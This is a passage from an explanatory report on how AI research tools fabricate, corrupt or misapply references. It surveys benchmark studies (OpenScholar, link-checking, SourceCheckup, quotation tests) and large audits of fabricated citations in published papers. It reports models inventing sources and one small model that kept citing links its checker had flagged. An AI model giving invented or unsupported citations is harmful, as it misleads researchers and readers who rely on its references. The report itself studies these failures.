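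The team also scored how well the citations supported the answers, using a measure called citation F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score combines $R$, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and $P$, the share of citations that contribute to that support. On computer-science questions, adding OpenScholar's database, search and feedback loop to GPT-4o raised its score from 0.1 to 39.5 out of 100. A system would score about 39.5 if both shares were around 40%, so even with these additions, many statements lacked full support or many citations didn't contribute to it. The automatic scoring may be harsh, since the university reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did.

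Retrieval improved the references much more than the answers. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by only 6.1% on correctness. OpenScholar's language model is much smaller, which may have held it back, but GPT-4o appears to have often given reasonable answers with invented sources. A reader who knows the subject and finds no errors in an answer therefore can't assume that its references are real.

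Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with answers by human experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 51% of the time, those from GPT-4o with OpenScholar's methods 70%, and those from GPT-4o alone 32%. Length may have helped the two OpenScholar versions, whose answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The article also quotes the paper's explanation that the AI answers offered more breadth and depth. The scientists' preferences are good evidence that the answers were useful, but weaker evidence that each citation supported its sentence.

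Asai also acknowledges that OpenScholar can still cite a paper from memory instead of from its search results, and that such a paper may not exist. The demo warns users by showing these citations without a link. Ai2 called the system a research prototype, as Meta had called Galactica a research project, but scientists soon began using the demo for their own work. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, the paper's senior author, said the demo drew far more queries than the team had expected.

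### Links that lead nowhere

Commercial tools usually search the open web instead of a fixed collection of papers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch checked about 23,000 links that ten systems gave in response to 100 research questions. Eight were models with ordinary web search, and two were deep research agents, which plan and run many searches before writing a long report.

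When a link failed, the researchers looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if they found one and as hallucinated if they didn't. The table lists half of the systems.

| System | Links checked | Failed | Failed and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
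| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

The two deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. However, Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the simpler systems. The gap therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, a restriction that other developers could adopt.

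They call their hallucination rates a lower bound, which is doubtful because a real page that disappeared before the Wayback Machine archived it counts as hallucinated. Links are also an imperfect stand-in for references, since a broken link can accompany a correctly described paper.

The share of links that failed also varied by field. In a larger set of questions covering 32 fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

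The researchers then gave three models urlhealth, a program that tests a link and looks for an archived copy, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Urlhealth could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed, often because a site blocked automated requests. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, dead links that urlhealth missed would make up about 1% to 2% of the total, more than the 0.1% to 0.8% recorded as failed.

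How well urlhealth works also depends on the model using it. GPT-5-nano, a small model, ran the checks but kept proposing links that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers failed.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

A working link is useful only if the page supports the statement it is cited for. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated test of this support. They collected 1,200 pages from two medical websites and a forum where people ask doctors questions, and had GPT-4 write a question based on each page. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 split the answers into separate statements, software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 judged whether any source in an answer supported each statement. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4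 agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors 88% of the time.

Only 40% to 70% of links from the four models without web access worked. Wu and colleagues found no invented links when GPT-4 could search with Bing, a better result than Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch later got for newer systems. Even so, about 30% of GPT-4's statements had no support from any source in the answer, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The scoring was generous, because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one the model had cited for something else. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same figures for GPT-4o with web search.

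*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in the same answers. Three open-weight models used ten biomedical databases to answer unsettled research questions and cited their sources by identifier. Of 4,863 identifiers, only about 35 (0.7%) matched no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the checking program recorded sources as missing when databases temporarily refused its requests.

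Next, an AI judge read the title and abstract behind each of 4,649 real identifiers and found that 15.9% did not support the claim. A second judge, from another developer, found 10.6%. People without medical training checked a sample and flagged fewer problems than the main judge, and Jeong has not yet had medical experts check the verdicts. The exact rate is uncertain, but by either judge's figure, unsupported citations outnumbered invented ones by more than ten to one.

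Some of these failures are closer to corrupted references. One model correctly gave a vaccine's effectiveness as about 91% and named the right trial, but attached the identifier of an eye study that does not mention vaccines. A program could catch this mistake by comparing the trial name in the text with the record for that identifier.

In a September 2026 study of heart medicine by Shin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 literature reviews using web search, and the researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references had problems, compared with 29.2% for Claude and 29.6% for Gemini. In 77% of the faulty references, a valid PubMed identifier led to a different article from the one cited. Only 0.6% of the faulty references were pure fabrications,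 which would be fewer than one in 500 of all the references.

Retrieval also helps only when the model uses it. On one of Jeong's harder question sets, two of the three models answered more than 60% of the time without consulting any database.

### Quotations as evidence

Tools could make it easier to check whether sources support their claims by quoting the passage behind each one. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They gave every model the same sections of the guidelines so that differences in search could not affect the results. Each model was told to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation. Software checked whether the quoted words appeared in the section, and an AI judge then decided whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim.

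All percentages in the table are shares of a model's clinical claims. The last column also counts claims for which a second search of the same sections found fully supporting quotations.

| Model | With a real quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
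| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted a guideline, but its quotations often omitted part of the evidence. For example, if a claim gives a drug, a dose and an age group, a quotation that covers only the drug and the dose only partly supports it. For claims outside the 37.1%, a doctor who read only the quotation could not have confirmed every detail, though the claims may still have been true and supported by the guidelines. A developer could recover much of the missing support by having the tool look for fuller quotations before it shows the answer.

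Zhang and colleagues had a model write every question from a passage in the guidelines, so there was always something relevant to quote. This may make the models look better than they are. Like Galactica's citation tests, this test can't show whether a model abstains when no source supports an answer.

### Papers a search misses

An answer can cite real papers accurately and still leave out most of the literature. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier human review had found 102. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Anthropic's Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. Together they found 57. Gemini reported 35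 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the rest.

Most of the missing articles were behind access barriers that a better model would not remove. After one of the researchers signed in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Some free articles were also inaccessible. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society because the society's website blocked its automated requests. OpenScholar has a similar limitation because its database contains only open-access papers.

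Three tools misclassified many articles even when the researchers gave them the full text of all 102. Each tool correctly identified the 18 articles that dealt with the Spanish plume in depth, but the tools also put 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing into the same group. A review based on that sorting could cite dozens of real papers as though they were important evidence on the subject.

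The study covers one topic and one exact phrase, and the researchers did not give all five tools the same access in the first comparison. The results for Codex and Claude Code before and after login are stronger evidence because the prompt stayed the same.

### Retracted papers

A retracted paper can pass tests of both existence and support. The link to Marsh and Oyelaran's retracted study may still work, and the text still reports that nurses reacted faster after coffee. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports a claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A retracted study usually fails the last of these tests.

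A search tool's warnings about retractions can only be as current as its index. OpenScholar's 2024 database included papers only up to October 2024, so that copy could not have recorded any later retraction. The fabrication and support rates in these tests don't count retracted papers separately, so they can't show how often tools cite them without a warning. To measure that, a tester could ask questions likely to turn up a retracted paper and count the answers that rely on it without mentioning the retraction.

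## Audits of published papers

Authors delete some of the false references that models give them, and editors or reviewers may catch others. Researchers have audited public papers to find out how many remain. Two audits that appeared in May 2026 each covered about 2.5 million papers. Both found a steep rise in fabricated references, but one audit's rate for biomedical articles is more than twenty times the other's. One team estimated a total statistically, while the other identified fabricated references individually.

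### A rise above the normal error rate

The statistical estimate comes from an audit by Zhenyue Zhao, Yin and colleagues, who examined 111 million references in papers from 2020 to August 2025. Three of their four collections hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv for mathematics, physics and computer science, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science, law and the humanities. The fourth is PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical articles, from which they took a random 10% sample.

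The team looked only for titles that do not exist, in four steps.

1. Software extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic works. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, since software had misread some of them, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
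4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

The leftover references were still a mixture of fabricated works, real works that the databases lacked, and titles the software had garbled. The team compared periods instead of sorting them. The unmatched share had stayed fairly stable through late 2022, so they took that level as the normal error rate and counted only the rise above it. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 references had no match before 2023 and 14 had none in 2025, the excess would be 4 per 1,000, or 0.4%, although nobody would know which 4 of the 14 were fabricated.

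| Collection | Papers | References | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last figure for PubMed Central appears to be scaled up from the sample to the whole archive. The team estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025, assuming the trends held until December.

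This method works only if nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. Databases may have been slower to index the newest papers, or scientists may have started citing more software and datasets that slipped past the second step. Still, there is good evidence that language models caused much of the rise. The rise appeared in all four collections, which cover different fields and process references differently. On arXiv, the subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher excess rates, with a correlation of 0.44. This evidence supports the cause of the rise better than its exact size. Yin and colleagues consider their total a lower bound because their title matching was lenient, but a growing gap in the databases would inflate it.

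The false references were spread thinly across many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 0.018 percentage points, while the share with up to 10% unmatched rose by 1.43 points. Removing the few worst papers would therefore not solve the problem. If a list of 50 references contains one false one, a reviewer who spot-checks three will usually miss it.

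### Authors, moderators and journals

To find out who cites fabricated work, Yin and colleagues gave each unmatched reference a probability of being fabricated, based on its date. In the example above, the probability for a 2025 reference would be 4/14, or about 29%. They then compared the citing papers with other papers from the same field and period.

Papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced senior authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparison papers. The difference was 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in output. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references. A newcomer is less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist, and a large team has more people who might notice. But newcomers may also use AI more,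 and the audit can't separate the two explanations.

The team could not identify many of the names in fabricated references. Where it could link a name on arXiv to a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. The names were also somewhat more often male. The skew towards prominent researchers fits the evidence that models memorize highly cited work best. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers, so AI tools may be shifting credit to them even when every reference exists.

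Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. The team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected and found an excess rate of 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators therefore remove some fabricated references when they reject papers for other reasons, but the team estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references get through.

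Peer review removed an even smaller share. When the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Some of these may have been ordinary errors, which reviewers have less reason to remove. Hallucinated references were markedly rarer in journals in the top tenth by impact and markedly more common in those in the bottom tenth, but between them the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

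### Fabricated references found individually

The other large audit, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, began with Topaz's own mistake. He told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He checked the references because he knew that models fabricate them, but a journal editor still found a false one that the chatbot had added.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit of 2,471,758 open-access papers that PubMed Central published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. For each reference with an identifier, software retrieved the record the identifier led to and compared it with the details in the citing paper. Filters then removed false alarms, such as mismatches caused by abbreviated titles. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed,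 Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It labelled a reference fabricated if none of the four had it, and classed it as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it labelled fabricated, or about 360 of 4,046, would be false alarms. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated the system on 500 records but left out considerable detail about its methods.

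The main result is that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Topaz confirmed in an interview that this rate counts references rather than affected papers. In early 2026, 36 papers per 10,000 were affected, with an average of about 1.6 fabricated references each.

The team reported a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers for review articles and 10.6 for other types. These rates must be for affected papers, although the interview describes them as references. The whole audit averaged 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which would fit these rates only if nearly every paper were a review. It averaged 11.4 affected papers per 10,000, which fits if reviews make up about an eighth of the total. Reviews have longer reference lists, so they may be no worse per reference.

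At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. The audit ended months before the *Lancet* letter appeared, and some of the papers were only weeks old. The figure is therefore better evidence of references going unnoticed than of publishers refusing to correct them.

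Both large audits found that fabricated citations rose most steeply from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the timing to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That is unconvincing, because 200 days after ChatGPT's launch was June 2023, and fabricated citations began rising at about the same time in preprints, which don't have the same delay. Yin and colleagues suggest that the rise came from AI tools gaining search and research assistants that add citations automatically. This fits the timing better, but tools with search rarely invent papers in tests. Growing use of AI may be enough to explain the rise.

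### Conference papers

Audits of single fields are small enough for people to check suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from three series of computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software compared cited titles with those in databases and flagged any without a close match. A 50-character title could differ by five characters and still pass. The software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping if they found a hallucinated one.

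Sakai and colleagues confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 papers, exactly a tenth of those flagged. The share of all papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last conference of the series, EMNLP 2025. They call their count a lower bound because they checked mainly references to work on arXiv or from the same conferences. But they also counted a reference when a similar paper existed and at least two details were wrong, so some of the references they counted are corrupted rather than fabricated.

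Papers with more candidates were more likely to contain a hallucinated reference. Of the papers with one candidate, 5.5% had a hallucinated reference, compared with 61% of those with four and all ten papers with nine or more. Misread titles are common, but they can't easily explain nine candidates in one paper.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, had a similar proportion of false alarms. Of 464 candidate references, 30 proved to be hallucinated. They appeared in 14 papers, all among the most recent. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Failed lookups usually result from ordinary errors, so audits need either a manual check or a baseline from earlier years.

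The most publicised conference audit came from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 for *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They listed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. One paper contained 13 of them. Some of the citations would have been obvious fakes to anyone who read the reference list, such as those to papers by "Firstname Lastname" or with preprint numbers ending in "XXXX".

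The company also counts real papers with invented or altered authors, which makes its definition broader than the *Lancet*'s. It has an obvious commercial interest in alarming results, and its report is also an advertisement. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the organisers of another conference, ICLR, hired GPTZero to check submissions after its earlier report on papers submitted there. However, an employee checked every citation on the NeurIPS list, and the company printed each one in full so that outsiders could check them too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reanalyses the whole list.

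The 1.1% is more likely to be too low than too high, because GPTZero wrote that it had found hundreds of hallucinated citations and published only 100. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used its own checker and estimated that roughly one in twenty of the same conference's 2025 papers contained at least two likely hallucinated references. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work didn't exist or the listed authors were substantially wrong. Its estimate is over four times GPTZero's share, even though it required two such references per paper instead of one.

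### The gap between the two large audits

The gap in biomedicine is much wider. Yin and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central has about 51.3 references per paper, so an excess rate of 0.27% implies

$$0.0027 \times 51.3 \times 10{,}000 \approx 1{,}390$$

fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is 24 times the 56.9 that Topaz and colleagues found in early 2026. Put another way, the estimate of 8,140 for August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz and colleagues identified in more than three years. The papers themselves are similar, since those in the *Lancet* audit had about 50.8 references each.

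The most likely explanation is that Topaz and colleagues left some references out. They checked only those with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) describe the requirement as a DOI or a PubMed identifier. Either way, fabricated references are probably common among those excluded, because a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. The audit included such a reference only if a person or software had given it another work's identifier.

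A fabrication rate of about 1.2% in the excluded group would be enough to close the gap. The group contains about 11.5 references per paper, or 115,000 per 10,000 papers, and about 1,330 of those would have to be fabricated. For comparison, Yin and colleagues put the rate for SSRN as a whole at 1.9%.

A commenter on Retraction Watch's report made the same argument and cited a 2025 materials science article with at least nine apparently invented references whose DOIs lead nowhere. The commenter found more than 300 other suspicious articles by searching reference lists for the placeholder surnames Doe and Smith together. The comment is anonymous, and the example was outside PubMed Central, but it shows the kind of reference that a check based on identifiers would miss.

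The conference audits also suggest that requiring an identifier lowers the count. Sakai and colleagues confirmed cases individually, as the *Lancet* team did, but did not require an identifier. They found 259 affected papers per 10,000 in 2025, compared with about 22 in the *Lancet* audit. This comparison is only suggestive, because computer scientists may use AI more than doctors do.

Two smaller causes could contribute to the gap. The filters in the *Lancet* audit may have removed real fabrications as well as false alarms, and without an estimate of recall, nobody knows how many. The statistical estimate may also be too high, if databases were missing more of the real literature in 2025 than in 2022. But even if half of the excess were unrelated to fabrication, the gap would still be twelvefold.

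The gap is smaller when measured by paper. Across the four collections, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points. The smallest increase, 200 papers per 10,000, is more than five times the 36 per 10,000 that Topaz and colleagues found in early 2026. The true difference may be larger, because many papers already had an unmatched reference for ordinary reasons, so adding a fabricated one would not change this count.

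A modest experiment could settle most of the question by drawing 2,000 references without identifiers from recent biomedical articles and looking up each one by hand. If the excluded references explain the gap, about 23 of the 2,000 should be fabricated. If only two or three are, the statistical estimate is probably too high. For now, the *Lancet* figure is best treated as a minimum, and the estimate by Yin and colleagues as a plausible but less certain total.

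### Tools, readers and newer models

A fabricated reference doesn't show which product produced it. Signs of AI writing in an abstract suggest that an author used a model but don't identify which one, and some authors may not have used one at all. Topaz and colleagues found two people who were the core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects such as gene editing and gut bacteria. This pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that sells fake or poor manuscripts. Sakai and colleagues add that authors can pick up a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Developers therefore can't use an audit to measure their own tool's fabrication rate, and customers can't use one to compare tools.

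A count of false references also cannot show whether they misled anyone. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* analysis "simplistic" in Retraction Watch because it did not separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. In a statement to Goldman, the NeurIPS board argued that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have given a model a partial citation and asked it to format the rest. At least one case on GPTZero's list fits this description. The authors replied that an error had occurred in generating the reference and named the real paper they had meant to cite, which has a different title and mostly different authors from those in the false reference.

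That defence is weaker for one paper in the *Lancet* audit, where 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. To measure the harm, someone would have to read each passage that cites a fabricated reference and judge whether the argument holds without it.

Improvements in models also take time to show up in audits. Yin and colleagues' data end in August 2025, when the rate was still climbing. The *Lancet* audit runs to February 2026, but with a publication delay of 100 to 200 days, its newest papers were submitted between about August and November 2025. A year later, Queen and Zou found that some of the strongest models now rarely invent references. Journal articles submitted at the end of September 2026 will mostly appear between January and April 2027, so preprints should show any improvement first. Even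 then, an audit would find no change if a typical model fabricated half as many references but twice as many authors relied on it.

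## How a false reference spreads

Authors can copy a reference from another paper's list without looking up the work, so one false entry may spread to several papers. This happened long before language models, and some of the best evidence on copying comes from ordinary misprints.

### Copied misprints

*Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) examined the 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless and found misprints in 196 of them. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most common one, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times. Most of those 78 authors had presumably copied the entry from someone else's reference list.

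Suppose the first author to make each misprint had consulted the paper, and everyone who repeated it had copied. If $D$ is the number of distinct misprints and $T$ the total, the share of citing authors who consulted the paper is

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

Simkin and Roychowdhury call 23% an upper bound, since some of the 45 may also have been copying when they slipped. They then modelled the process. Each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites the work, and either consults the original, with probability $R$, or copies the entry. In both cases the author has a small chance of adding a new misprint. For $N$ citations in total, the model gives

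$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N-T}{N-D} = \frac{45}{196} \times \frac{4104}{4255} \approx 0.22$$

This version assumes that the proportion of misprinted citations has stabilized. Starting the model from a single correct citation instead lowered the estimate to 17%.

One objection is that misprinted citations are a biased sample, because people who copy citations can repeat others' errors as well as make their own. In *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006), the same researchers reply that the sample still shows how often authors copy a typical entry. The 45 original misprints led to 151 copies, about 3.4 per misprint. If authors copy correct entries just as often, 3.4 authors copy the citation for every one who consults the paper, and the share of consulters is $1/(1+3.4)$, again about 23%.

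Copying an entry also doesn't prove that the author never read the paper, since they could have read it and then copied the reference from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit they can't rule this out. They count anyone who at least consulted the original or a trusted database as a "reader", so their result is more about checking references than reading.

In arguing against coincidence, they say there are 10,000 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong. There are only 36, because each of the four digits can change to nine others. A few authors may therefore have made the same mistake independently, which would make 23% less firm as an upper bound. Coincidence still can't plausibly explain 78 identical misprints.

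Earlier estimates varied widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up by the same pair, describes a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book had misquoted. Broadus estimated that 23% of the references were copied, far below the roughly 77% that the misprint model implies. Another study, of only seven papers, put the share at six out of seven.

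Copying can also make a work famous. In a second model, Simkin and Roychowdhury had imaginary scientists pick three papers at random, cite them, and copy each of their references with a probability of one in four. About one paper in 600 ended up with more than 500 citations, which would be 40 of the roughly 24,000 papers that the journal *Physical Review D* published between 1975 and 1994. The real number was 44. The match doesn't prove that physicists cite this way, but the model produces it without considering a paper's quality or whether anyone has read it.

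### The paper that nobody wrote

Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistician at Leiden University, was reading an Elsevier journal's instructions for authors when he noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, dated 2000. He once had a colleague called Van de Geer, so he looked for the paper. It didn't exist. Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference.

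*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that by October 2017, the citation database Web of Science listed 398 citations of a paper that doesn't exist. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, most of them in Elsevier's Procedia series. The Procedia template included the paper as an example in its reference list, and some authors apparently forgot to delete it. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake.

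Leftover template text only partly explains the citations in journals. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found that total citations had passed 500, and that 19 journal articles had cited the phantom in 2018 and 2019. Of the 11 she could read in full, three listed it without citing it in the text, but eight used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. In six of those eight, it was the first entry in a numbered reference list. If an author leaves the template's example at the top of the list, any "1" in the text meant for the author's own first source points to the phantom instead. Harzing suspects that numbering hid the errors, perhaps together with a bug in the typesetting software.

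The phantom therefore spread mainly from a common source, whereas the physics misprints spread from paper to paper. Language models are also a common source, because two authors who ask the same model about the same topic may receive the same invented paper. So a false reference that appears in five articles doesn't prove that four authors copied it from the first.

Google Scholar also helps such references spread by creating entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists and showing a citation count beside them. A blog post hosted by Rutgers University (2020) recorded 1,180 citations for the Van der Geer paper that November. A student who sees that number has good reason to think the paper is important, and an author who searches for the title to check it will find an entry.

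These entries can also mislead auditors. Yin and colleagues accepted titles that several papers had cited. This rule avoids wrongly flagging old books and obscure reports as fabricated, but it would also accept a nonexistent work if enough people had copied the reference.

### From hypothesis to fact

Citation can spread a false or weak claim even when every reference is real. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages them. Greenberg, a Harvard neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

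Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The ten papers received 214 citations in total, and 94% went to the four that supported the claim.

Review articles amplified the imbalance. A citation path is a chain of papers in which each cites the next for the claim. Supportive paths multiplied 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, to 220,553, while critical paths reached only 28. Four reviews by a single research group, none with new data on the claim, lay on 95% of all paths. Each new paper can add thousands of paths, so the count exaggerates the growth in evidence or even in opinion, but it shows that readers had far more routes to the supportive papers than to the critical ones.

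Some citations changed what the source had said. Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Another paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", but a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations used to support claims about when the deposits appear, nine were to papers that didn't mention the timing.

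Greenberg also requested 27 successful grant applications from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency released nine, apparently those closest to the topic, and he found biased or distorted citation in eight. Because of that selection, the share is weak evidence about grants in general. He studied only one claim and did not test whether it was true. But *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to figures about food and water, following thousands of citations to see whether the chains end in a source for the number or in a paper that gives none.

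None of Greenberg's cases involved a fabricated reference. The experiments existed, so anyone who followed the citations back to them could have found the problem. Readers can't do that when the citations lead to a fabricated reference, because there is no source to check.

### Machine-written papers in the search results

Language models produce whole papers as well as references, and some of these papers appear on Google Scholar. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched for two phrases common in ChatGPT's answers, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers. In 88, the authors had declared their use of AI or had a legitimate reason for the phrase, such as quoting a chatbot. The other 139 looked deceptive.

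Most of the 139 papers were in journals outside the main indexes, but 19 were in indexed journals. Google Scholar listed them alongside ordinary research and offered no filter for peer-reviewed work. Copies had also spread to other sites, including the networking site ResearchGate. The 20 papers on health appeared at 46 web addresses, and the 27 on the environment at 56. A journal that retracts one of these papers can't remove the copies on other sites.

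The search could find only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrase, so the total cannot be estimated from the 139 it found. Haider and colleagues also did not count how many later papers cited those 139. They showed that the papers were easy to find and had spread to many sites. This means the papers could have influenced other research, but it is not evidence that they did.

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" can be traced further back. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s that were printed in columns. Digitisation software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.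 By April 2025, it appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. One had an Elsevier editor as its senior author, and the publisher told Retraction Watch (2025) that it was "content" with the wording. Elsevier later corrected one of the papers.

Snoswell, who had also tried out Galactica in 2022, and his colleagues gave several models passages from the 1950s articles and had them continue the text. GPT-3 and later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on what is known about each model's training text, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

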